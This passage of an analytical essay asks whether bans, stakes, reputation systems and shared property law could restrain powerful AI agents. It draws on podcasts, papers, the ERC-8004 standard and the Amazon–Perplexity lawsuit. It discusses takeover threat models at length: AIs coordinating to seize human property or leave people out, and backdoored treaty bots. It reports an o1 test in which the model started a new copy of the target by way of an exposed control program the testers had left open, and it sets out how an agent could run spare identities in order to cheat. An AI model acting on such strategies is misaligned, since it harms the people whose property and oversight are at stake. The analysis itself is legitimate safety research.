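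There are two problems with applying this to AIs. First, the Bolsheviks took property from people who were farming and running factories, so it is unsurprising that output fell. The nearest equivalent to a person living on investments is a landlord, and these figures do not show how much output Russia would have lost by expropriating only landlords. Second, economic collapse deters those who expect to suffer from it, and they may not be the ones who decide. Russia's rulers did not change course quickly when the economy collapsed. They intensified the policy in 1920, as the civil war wound down, and dropped it only when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened to start another civil war.

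### Cutting out only the idle

Filan made the first of these points in general terms on AXRP. Alaskans work and are much like other Americans. But if people produced nothing, AIs could take their property and leave every producer's property alone, so no producer would have reason to worry. In the inequality above, r would be close to zero, so even a small x would be worth taking.

Assadi answered with an imaginary economy that has three classes of AI, from A, the least capable, to C, the most capable. People are less capable than all three and do no work. Filan thought the A class could feel safe even if people lost everything, since the B and C classes would still need its labour. But Assadi expects better AIs to replace the A class eventually, leaving it idle but with savings, like the people before it. A rule that lets the strong take property from those who are no longer useful would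 then hurt the A class too. The B class can foresee the same fate, and so can the C class if more capable AIs are coming.

This is a good reply, but it works only if AI progress continues after people have become obsolete. Filan found that plausible, though he thought AI might reach a physical limit beyond which nobody could build a better one. Assadi suggested that even a perfectly efficient AI could lose its market if fashions changed. A distant loss is also a weak deterrent. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, losing everything 20 rounds from now counts only 12% as much as losing it now.

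The AIs must also have savings and care what happens to them after they stop working. An AI that never expects to retire, because its owner will upgrade it, has less to fear. When Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too, Filan replied that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain that way.

Assadi thought that even a class of AIs that was safe from obsolescence and did 60% of all the work might leave people alone, for fear that weaker AIs would strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that this top class could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers, whereas a conqueror of Alaska couldn't replace Alaskans with copies of himself. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the victims could destroy the computers the top class wanted. He added that if the economy always needs small, cheap models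 for repetitive work, the top class would have to rebuild them. Neither knew how well owners would protect valuable computers. In Grace's terms, the top class might already be the majority that plotters have to recruit, in which case only the threat of a strike would be left to deter it.

There is some discouraging evidence about how people respond to this sort of reasoning. People kill pigs, even though they might worry that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they have thought about the danger more than anyone. Assadi replied that animals kill one another, so there is no shared rule for people to break, and that the worry has not occurred to most of the public. He also said he would think about becoming a vegetarian again.

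One person's dinner hardly changes the precedent, and neither would the choice of one AI among millions. If the others are going to rob people anyway, an AI that abstains gives up its share of the loot and makes itself no safer. Fear of the precedent can restrain a class of AIs that decides together, but if they decide separately, the coalition has to punish individual thieves.

### The danger of a clear line

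Both of Grace's safeguards weaken if there is an obvious place for the law to stop. Game theorists call an option that people converge on without discussing it a *focal point*. If "AIs against people" were a focal point, nobody would have to recruit plotters one at a time, because each AI could expect the others to side with their own kind. The risk of exposure would largely disappear. Robbing people would also set a weaker precedent if no other division in society were as sharp, because the AIs could treat the seizure as a special case and expect it to end there.

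Grace advises blurring the line between people and machines. She would like a wide range of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and plenty of small trades and friendships between them. She thinks it would be a terrible mistake to start with separate laws or legal systems for people and machines. Hanson gives similar advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He wants people and machines to live intermingled, so that natural alliances include both, and to settle disputes within and between the groups through the same institutions.

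Assadi argues that denying AIs all rights would itself draw the line between humans and AIs. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the remaining French killed. But giving AIs a special set of rights would also draw a line. The conditions Salib and Goldstein favour, such as human oversight of self-improvement and unusually heavy fines, would apply to AIs because they are AIs. A lawmaker who took Grace's advice would try to write such rules for any sufficiently powerful party, including companies and states.

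Filan's distinction between those who work and those who do not is harder to weaken through legislation. It would become less clear only if many AIs also lived on their savings, and people may be the only large group that does so until the first generation of AIs becomes obsolete.

### Losing part of what people own

AIs might also take a large part of people's property and leave the rest. Assadi retells a story that the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The British in India likewise let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948. Assadi thinks conquerors have seldom taken everything (his clearest exception is Tasmania), and that they often had good selfish reasons for restraint.

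Assadi's closest example of a rational partial seizure is Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans. Jefferson wanted peoples such as the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up most of the rest in a half-forced sale. Assadi calls this economically rational but unjust. Andrew Jackson later broke the treaties and expelled the Cherokees. Assadi considers that a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave tribes further west good reason to distrust American promises and fight.

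AIs might find a heavy tax more tempting than outright seizure because it would damage confidence less. Owners already live with taxes, and most keep working. If AIs dominated the legislature, they could legally tax idle wealth at 90%, although a general tax would also fall on retired AIs. People might still do well, since a family whose fortune had grown a hundredfold would have ten times what it started with after losing nine tenths of it. But AIs could also bid up the price of land and energy, as in Hanson's second fear, and a family that had to buy food at those prices might be no better off.

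Small seizures could also lead to larger ones. Filan imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting some kind of expropriation, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts one is 39%. Assadi told AXRP that this was somewhat concerning, but that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson, its president.

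Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks much of the risk that remains even with property rights comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy and no longer depends on it.

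## The case for entry rules, stakes and lasting identities in agent networks

Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on a legislature granting AIs rights, and Hanson's depends on AIs valuing a common law. Many engineers and economists would start smaller, with the markets and software through which agents find and pay one another. Whoever builds a marketplace can decide what an agent must show or deposit before it trades, who can see its record, and what it loses if it cheats. Such a marketplace also avoids two weaknesses of exclusion among people. Anyone can look up a cheat in a shared public record, even if the victim stays silent, and software can impose a penalty without a vote.

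In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to trade too fast for people to supervise each deal, and they want designers to build safeguards in advance. Under a good reputation system, an agent would gain more in the long run from membership and good standing than from a single deception, as the member's condition requires.

Signed credentials could carry an agent's reputation. A marketplace might sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 sales. The seller keeps the statement, and later buyers who trust the marketplace can rely on it after checking the signature. Tomašev and colleagues add that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Whoever issues and revokes the credentials would then control access to the network.

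Exclusion can be partial, temporary or permanent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose three tiers for agents that conspire against customers. Under *soft exclusion*, an agent keeps working but has fewer partners, no access to the most valuable deals, and closer scrutiny. *Hard exclusion* removes it for a fixed time or number of transactions. Repeat or serious offenders face *permanent debarment*. Development banks already punish contractors similarly. The World Bank debarred Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airports project, and a Philippine contractor for four and a half years over collusion and corruption.

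Soft exclusion is easier to impose on a powerful member than a full ban, because the others keep some of their business with it. It also deters less. If the member with an outside option of 4 kept dealings worth 7 per round instead of 10, it would expect to lose only 13.5 even from a permanent restriction, less than the 20 it would gain by cheating.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent that a network punished yesterday may be unaware of it today. He wants the system to block such an agent instead of expecting it to reform. Blocking protects the other members, but it can deter misconduct only through the person or company that sends the agent. Johnson designed a scale of sanctions on this principle, but his simulation never triggered them, so they remain untested.

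### Returning under a new name

These tiers mean little if a banned agent can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem when it mainly concerned people in chat rooms and on eBay. They retell the story of a woman who joined an online support group and made up an eating disorder to win sympathy. When the members found her out, she moved to another group and then another. In the last report of her, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

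In their model, a large population pairs off at random in each round. When two cooperators meet, each gets 1. When two cheats meet, both get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave permanently and newcomers replace them. Every player can look up what any name has done, but not who is behind it.

If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and find everyone cooperative again. The players could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single slip would end cooperation for everyone.

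Under a sturdier convention, newcomers *pay their dues*: veterans sometimes cheat them, and they put up with it because they will soon be veterans themselves. If 10% of players leave each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. The average player then earns about 5% less than under full cooperation. If 25% leave each round, the loss is about 14%, which is a worry for markets full of short-lived agents. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other convention does appreciably better.

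In practice, dues can be milder than this. Sellers on eBay waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and people who traded cards for the game Magic expected the partner without a reputation to send their cards first.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it works badly when some members are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who value money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If 10% of players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and registering again, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in a lifetime. Any fee the poor can afford is therefore too low to stop the wealthy from cheating, and an agent backed by a large company would be among the wealthy.

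Friedman and Resnick preferred a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the new name without seeing it, like someone signing the outside of a sealed envelope so that carbon paper copies the signature onto the page inside. Other members then know that the holder cannot get a second name of this kind, but do not learn who the holder is. Members can still meet people who use ordinary names, and have good reason to distrust them.

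This works because the intermediary can recognise someone who has applied before. Tomašev and colleagues describe newer ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human being, including iris scans. A scan can tie an AI agent to a person, but it cannot show that the agent is the same one as last week, because an AI has no iris of its own and is easy to copy.

Exclusion is a much weaker deterrent when members can easily get new names. In the worked example, cheating brought a gain of 20, and permanent exclusion brought an expected loss of 27. Suppose instead that an excluded member can regain full membership under a new name after losing two rounds. The expected loss falls to 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) × 6, or about 5.1. Even certain detection would raise it only to about 10.3, which is still less than 20, so the member cheats.

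### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In that example, every cheat gains 20. In practice, customers entrust more to an agent with a good record, so it can steal more. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when such an agent would gain more by stealing and starting again than by keeping its reputation.

They give a reputation two parts. The *level*, F, is the average of the agent's ratings, and the *maturity*, M, measures how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. A perfect score from three customers may therefore attract less business than a slightly lower score from thousands. In the numerical version, the volume of business is

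y = √(F × M)

An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business and can spend money on better work to improve its ratings. A cheat takes a share θ of everything customers have entrusted to it, pays to re-enter the market, and starts again with almost no reputation.

The choice is easiest to see in the limiting case where reputations hardly change from one period to the next. An agent that stays honest then earns f · y / (1 − d) in total, where d is the discount factor as before. If it cheats, it gets θ · y at once, less the re-entry cost, plus whatever it can earn from its fresh start. Every extra unit of business adds θ to the value of cheating and f / (1 − d) to the value of honesty. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if

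θ > f / (1 − d)

Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6%, the share a cheat can take at 70% and the re-entry cost at 0.05. A new identity has F and M values of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give the following values.

| Agent | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| **Volume of 0.3** | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| **Volume of 1** | 0.600 | 0.655 |
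| **Volume of 1, with a 10% stake** | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, the smaller agent stays honest but the larger one cheats, because cheating becomes worthwhile above a volume of about 0.45. If agents are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, those of every size stay honest, because the future fees on a unit of business are worth 1.2, well above the 0.7 that an agent could take by cheating.

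An agent planning one large theft would therefore have good reason to behave perfectly for a long time beforehand. Its spotless record would show that cheating had not been worthwhile so far, which would give little assurance to customers about to trust it with much more.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a 300-by-300 grid of possible reputations and measured the share at which an agent does better by cheating. Larger stakes and greater patience generally shrank that share. The simple formula gave the boundary between honesty and cheating almost exactly when new information made up 0.1% of a reputation each period, but became less accurate as that figure rose towards 20%.

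Their simulations also showed that cheating is generally profitable in fewer cases when the cheat has to start again under a new identity than when it keeps the old one with a worse score. This differs from Friedman and Resnick, for whom new names were the problem, because a new identity in these simulations attracts only 1% of the largest possible volume, which puts newcomers at a heavy disadvantage. An agent will not voluntarily give up a mature identity that a few bad ratings hardly damage, so the market has to strip a cheat of its record.

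Heavy dues would do less to deter a very capable agent that could rebuild its reputation quickly. It might also run several identities at once and let the spare ones mature until it needed them.

### What a stake adds

In the last row of the table, the agent must deposit 10% of the business it handles and forfeits the deposit if it cheats. Honesty then pays better than cheating, even though locked-up money costs the agent 3% per period in this calculation. A deposit of about 8% would have been enough.

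In the worked example, the threat of losing two rounds is worth 5.1, so a stake has to supply the remaining 14.9. Because the other agents catch only half of all cheats, the stake must be about 30 and be forfeited as soon as cheating is detected. If they caught one in ten, it would have to be about 190. A stake can therefore make up for names that are easy to replace, but it has to be much larger when detection is poor.

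A stake's great advantage over a ban is that the network already has the money, so nobody has to recognise the cheat later. Trade can continue, as it can with Salib's fines, so the other members have less reason to excuse the cheat. But with a stake, no court has to collect the money.

The main drawback is that stakes tie up capital. The member in the example values money next round at 10% less than money now, so locking up 30 without interest costs it about 3 per round, half of the 6 it gains by belonging. Because membership is then worth less, losing two rounds of it is a weaker threat, and the stake has to rise to about 36.

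This cost may keep a powerful agent from joining. If its outside option is 9, a stake of about 38 would be enough to deter it from cheating. But tying up that much would cost it 3.8 per round, and it gains only 1 by belonging, so it would stay out. The network could exempt it from the stake. Or it could pay interest on the deposit, as Gatta and colleagues suggest. With full interest, a stake of 38 would deter a member that no length of ban could. This is probably the best argument for using stakes to restrain powerful agents, provided that they want to join and cannot seize the deposit.

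Gatta and colleagues identify two other side effects. Raising the required stake never makes honest agents work harder, and may make them work less hard, because each unit of business earns them less. If locking up money is very costly, a larger stake can also narrow the gap between honesty and cheating for the busiest agents, though in the limiting case it never turns an honest agent into a cheat.

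A bond also requires someone to decide when an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a disadvantage compared with fees, because it requires a central authority and many internet users distrusted central authorities. Anyone who controlled the decision could take deposits from honest members, so there would be a strong incentive to capture the position.

Some developers are trying to automate the decision. In a post in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, the builders of a system called AgentChain describe their method for computing jobs. A worker posts a bond and returns a result, which anyone may challenge. The software narrows the disagreement to a single step of the calculation, checks that step and takes the loser's bond. This suits a calculation with one right answer, but it would not settle whether an agent had negotiated in good faith.

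### Who counts as the same agent

Bans and reputations both depend on being able to identify the agents in a network. Idowu and colleagues imagine a marketplace that bans "Model A", whose developer then releases "Model A.1" with its parameters shifted by 1%. They regard it as an open question how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one. A network could penalize the running copy, the model or the owner, but each choice has problems.

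Banning a single copy of an agent does its owner almost no harm, because the owner can start another. A ban would matter more to a copy that had built up its own savings, memories or customers and could not take them with it.

A ban on the whole model would exclude every copy, including thousands that had served other people well. This makes some sense, because copies share their faults and the ban would give the developer a strong reason to correct them. But if half the market relied on that model, few members would want to enforce the ban, and the most popular models would be the most likely to get exemptions.

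Owners have names and bank accounts, so they are the easiest to punish. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that would register every agent to a person or company legally responsible for everything it does. They compare such registers with the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed on its subjects, partly to tax them. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the owner of an agent with very general instructions may foresee little of what it does. Their alternative, which resembles Salib and Goldstein's proposal, is to give the agent assets of its own that a court could seize.

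Today's agents mostly spend their owners' money, so it makes sense for stakes to target the owners. But if an agent has goals its owner does not share, losing the owner's money might not deter it. A stake would restrain such an agent only if the agent had its own use for the money.

### The standards that exist

Developers have already written standards for agents to identify and pay one another, though these do little to exclude anyone. According to Gatta and colleagues, the payment system x402 came first, in May 2025. It handles the kind of small purchases that agents already make. ERC-8183, a draft from February 2026, covers larger jobs. A client puts the payment in escrow, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

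*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for agent reputation on the public blockchain Ethereum. It proposes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and records the address that controls it. The reputation registry helps clients publish feedback, and the validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. In the August 2025 draft, when an agent accepts a job, it authorises the client to leave feedback. The blockchain keeps a permanent record of that authorisation, but the ratings are stored in files elsewhere.

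The ERC-8004 draft has functions for registering an agent and updating its details, but none for expelling it. Each marketplace or client decides whom to trust, and De Rossi and colleagues leave stakes and forfeits to other protocols. The standard also does not stop an owner from registering again. It establishes only what Gatta and colleagues call an agent's *protocol identity*, its entry in the registry. It does not establish the agent's *economic identity*, the party that ultimately answers for it.

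Even the protocol identity may not stay with the same agent. In the later design that Gatta and colleagues describe, the identity is a type of token that people can sell. A buyer could acquire a mature reputation and exploit it without having spent years behaving well to build it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a market in agents' records would be desirable. An agent's software can also change while its identity stays the same. In an earlier post in the *ERC-8004* thread, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not include its language model, even though agents with different models can behave very differently.

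### Amazon and Perplexity

A US lawsuit raises the more basic question of whether a website can legally keep an agent out. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon alleges that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer and refused to stop when asked.

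Amazon also says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, then resumed it with the assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. If that is true, Perplexity re-entered under a new identity without paying any dues.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon's store. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect and set it aside on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, applies to AI agents (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

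The case depended on who was accessing Amazon's store. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces a passage of the opinion that describes how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It therefore "cannot operate wholly independently". The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Act.

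Amazon could presumably still close the accounts of customers who use Comet, but it would lose their purchases. Excluding an agent costs a shop much less if the shop can keep the customer.

McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court sent the case back to the district judge for further proceedings. Yona (2026) describes the ruling as narrow and reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argues in the petition that the ruling has made it harder for website owners to set terms of entry for "potentially destructive AI agents".

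A software trade association supported the petition on 31 August, while it was still pending. In its brief, the association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

The court was considering an assistant that acts on a user's directions. An agent that chose its own purchases and paid from its own wallet would be harder to treat as part of somebody's browser. A shop might then have a stronger case for excluding the agent itself, but the shop would still have to recognise the agent when it came back.

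## The case that strong AIs would leave, combine or take control

Barring an AI agent from a network deters bad behaviour only if the agent would want to return. Sceptics think a sufficiently capable AI would not need to, because it could take what it wanted, deal only with other AIs, or end up controlling the network.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AIs with almost any goal will tend to improve themselves, behave more like the rational agents of economics and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteract these tendencies. Many arguments that strong AIs would leave, combine or take control start from this idea. An AI with these tendencies could threaten people without disliking them, because they own things it can use.

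### Winning at little cost

Whether a strong AI would attack humans depends on its chances of success. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the basic AI drives are less dangerous in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and it has less reason to attack rather than cooperate.

Under the takeover condition, if winning is worth 100 to an AI, losing is worth nothing and cooperating is worth 1, a chance of just over 1% is enough to make an attack worthwhile. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in value between cooperating and winning. An AI that cared little for anything beyond its first million dollars might get 99 from cooperating, and would then need a chance of more than 99%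 to make an attack worthwhile.

This is reassuring about AIs of roughly human strength, but not about an AI that is certain to win without destroying much.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. He is answering some optimists who say the solar system has room for everyone. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77 that he could easily afford but has no reason to give.

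People could not expect to buy sunlight from strong AIs. Yudkowsky compares that plan to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77 when he can buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not help, because it assumes that both parties go on existing.

The comparison with Arnault overlooks the difference between refusing to give and taking, since he may not give strangers $77 but doesn't steal it from them either. If x in the earlier inequality for robbing a minority is Earth's share of the sunlight, an extra one-in-2.2-billion risk of losing everything cancels the gain from taking it. A tiny deterrent would therefore be enough, and Yudkowsky's argument works only if there is practically none. There might be none if the AI had no equals and people could not hurt it. Earth would also be a small prize only after the AI had expanded beyond it. Before the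 AI left, people's mines, power stations and chip factories would be the most useful things within its reach.

Yudkowsky also gives reasons to doubt that Shulman's easily satisfied AIs would last. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an industrious one to work for it, since that could take the least effort.

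He adds that training an AI on harder problems makes it more tenacious. His example is a security test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text. A fault in the test had kept the target from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. Persistence at an assigned task is very different from wanting the whole Sun, but the commercial argument requires only one developer who prefers a more ambitious AI.

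Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 5* makes two central claims, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Even if both are true, people might still be safe if an AI would lose more than it gained by fighting them. A response to the book in Lawfare leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

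An AI could probably win with few losses only if it were far ahead of its rivals as well as of people. Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI like that, but he put the chance of a sudden software-driven leap at only 5 to 10%. His estimate depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. When AIs do the research, each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the last if this number is above one, and more time if it is below one. Assadi thought the recent figure for AI was about as likely to be above one as below it, though the data were very noisy. He then lowered the odds because a sudden leap would leave no time to build more chips or gather much new data from the world.

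### What people could buy from ants

People who expect no mercy from a superior AI often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could clean pipes, drive other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks, and we can't force them to do this work.

They would also be cheap. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3, and Grace guesses that $5 would hire them. For that they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria. (She works this out from how long meat ants take to strip the carcass of a bandicoot, a small marsupial.)

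She thinks the deal never happens because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. An ant may also be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they wouldn't have this communication problem, and a bargain doesn't have to involve ideas that only the cleverer party understands.

Grace accepts that people may have less to offer AIs than ants have to offer people, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything that people can. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way.

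That last bargain is not very comforting, because householders who would gladly put out a plate of honey if the ants left would also gain if the ants left merely to avoid being killed. Communication makes a deal possible, but the weaker party gets only a little more than it would from a fight, unless somebody else will take its side.

### A network without people

An AI too weak to win alone might still do without people if other AIs would deal with it. In the earlier worked example, membership was worth 10 per round, and a member cheated once it could earn more than about 5.6 per round outside. Suppose an AI trades with both people and other AIs, and only the people ban it for cheating. It keeps what it earns from the other AIs, so the ban deters it only if people supply at least about 4.4 of the 10. As AIs do more business with one another, people's share could fall below that level without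 any AI plotting it.

Deliberate cooperation between AIs would be worse for people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave humans out. One AI might dominate the rest. Several might build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing.

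*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would side with each other even if people tried to prevent it by playing them off against each other, for example by having one supervise another. Rivalry between strong powers has often done little for weaker groups. For example, European powers fought one another over their colonies but left their native allies out of many of the deals they made.

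Assadi considers whether AIs with superhuman coordination could seize people's property together, but doubts that they would ever act as one. Bargaining theory gives two reasons why even fully rational parties fail to agree. One is that they have private information that is risky to reveal. For example, a state that proves how good its weapons are may also show its enemy how to defeat them. The other is that a party may be unable to commit its future self to keeping a promise.

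Both problems would shrink if AIs could read each other's code and see what it would do. But Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so handing over the weights proves less than it seems to. He finds more promise in *treaty bots*, AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Even so, one party could hide a back door in the bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the bot for one. A joint successor could also contain a back door, which could give one party everything.

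Assadi saw even less value in merging AI models. He told AXRP that engineers can average two models of the same dimensions, but that he knew of no product that used the result.

Filan thought AIs would still have advantages. Developers can log an AI's training data and settings, so AIs could check how alike they were, and exact copies would have good reason to expect similar behaviour from each other. An AI might also run a detailed simulation of a prospective partner. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, and said he would like to put a simulation of a potential business partner through a thousand situations to see whether any led to fraud. People could take part if computers could simulate them too, but Filan expected AIs to be much cheaper to simulate. A network that relied on such checks might therefore exclude people simply because vetting them cost too much.

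Filan also suggested that coordination might suddenly improve. Language and trade let people cooperate in ways that other animals can't, and it would be a strange coincidence if people had already found every such advance. He couldn't say what the next one would be, but he thought this was partly excusable because people might not understand it.

Assadi replied that the leap might never come, that people might upgrade themselves and make it too, and that AIs left behind would also have reason to fear being next. He also compared a man selling ice cream on a beach with Amazon. The man understands little of how Amazon organises its staff, software and contracts, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream.

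Filan thought this was good evidence that few differences in sophistication matter, but not that none do. The man is safe partly because courts and police have authority over both him and Amazon, but nobody would have authority over a coalition that held most of the world's power.

Even a lasting balance between AIs might not protect people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a fairly stable world where many AIs compete and cooperate, but might copy themselves until resources run short. Few AIs in such a crowded population would have savings to protect, which would weaken the reason Assadi expects them to respect idle wealth, namely that they hope to keep their own. They could also use the energy that kept a person alive to run more copies.

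### The Tasmanians

The British colonisation of Tasmania is the strongest historical counterexample to the view that the strong will leave the weak their property. Assadi himself calls it the most plausible example he knows of a total seizure that clearly served the conquerors' interests.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In Assadi's account, its small population gradually lost many techniques, perhaps even the ability to make fire, though he notes that others dispute this. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians lived in family bands and had no central government. Bands and settlers killed each other in scattered fighting, and the colonists eventually removed the few survivors to an island, where most died. Sealers had taken some Tasmanian women as wives, and their descendants are still alive.

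According to Assadi, the Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family nobles because that made Mexico easier to run, whereas the settlers in Tasmania wanted land and had little use for the people on it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

Assadi thinks the case differs from the AI case in two ways. The gap in capability was enormous from the first meeting, and the two sides had never shared a system of property. Filan said the gap between AIs and people would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed, but expected AIs and people to have lived under the same law for a long time by then.

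The Cherokees are a problem for this reply, since Jackson expelled them even though they had treaties and had adopted a system of government similar to the American one. Assadi's suggestion that the Tasmanians were simply impossible to negotiate with is also wrong. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. They had no court or ally that could hold the British to the agreement.

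Assadi concludes that people are in most danger if they suddenly encounter a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs. They are safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people, because the AIs will then come to depend on existing law.

### Losing control without a breach

Gradual change has its own danger. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies all need human labour today, so people can bring an institution down by leaving it. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which makes it harder for a commander to stage a coup. A commander with a fully automated army would not need soldiers' consent.

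In this case the powerful members are the people who do the work. Losing them would badly hurt the institution, so the possibility of their leaving restrains whoever runs it. Automation weakens that restraint even if every AI does exactly as its owner asks.

People could also lose control without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. They argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AIs took over the work that had made those systems depend on people.

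A payment network whose staff decide which agents to exclude might buy an AI to summarise the cases, and later ask it to recommend decisions. If the recommendations were good, the staff might approve nearly all of them, and the network might not replace people who retire. Eventually the AI would decide whom to exclude, including other AIs and their owners.

This is capture, but no penalty for misconduct would have prevented it, because the AI never cheated. It also never tried to take control in a way that could have failed. The network could keep humans making the final decisions, but its rulings might then be slower and worse, and it might lose customers to a rival that accepted full automation.

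*Give AIs a stake in the future* is more hopeful about gradual change, though it accepts that AIs will completely outcompete people economically. People's shares, and any state income funded by taxing AIs, will then have value only if today's laws and contracts survive. But thousands of firms will gradually become mixtures of people and AIs, which gives lawmakers a chance to ensure that AIs benefit from working within those laws. Assadi likewise expects AIs to earn higher wages than people, invest them and end up with most of the world's property, almost regardless of what people do. He doesn't regard this as a disaster, as long as people keep what they own.

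However, AIs could treat people well without giving them control. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses the example of cats, which have been remarkably successful at getting people to feed them, pet them and often provide medical care. People also cooperate to spay cats, and cats cannot influence that. If AIs ran the courts and left people's savings alone, people might live very comfortably but would have little power to change a rule that went against them.

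### Where the four positions part

The sceptics disagree with the advocates of trade, shared law and network rules about three conditions that must hold for the threat of exclusion to keep a strong AI cooperative.

| | Trade with people | Shared law | Network rules | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
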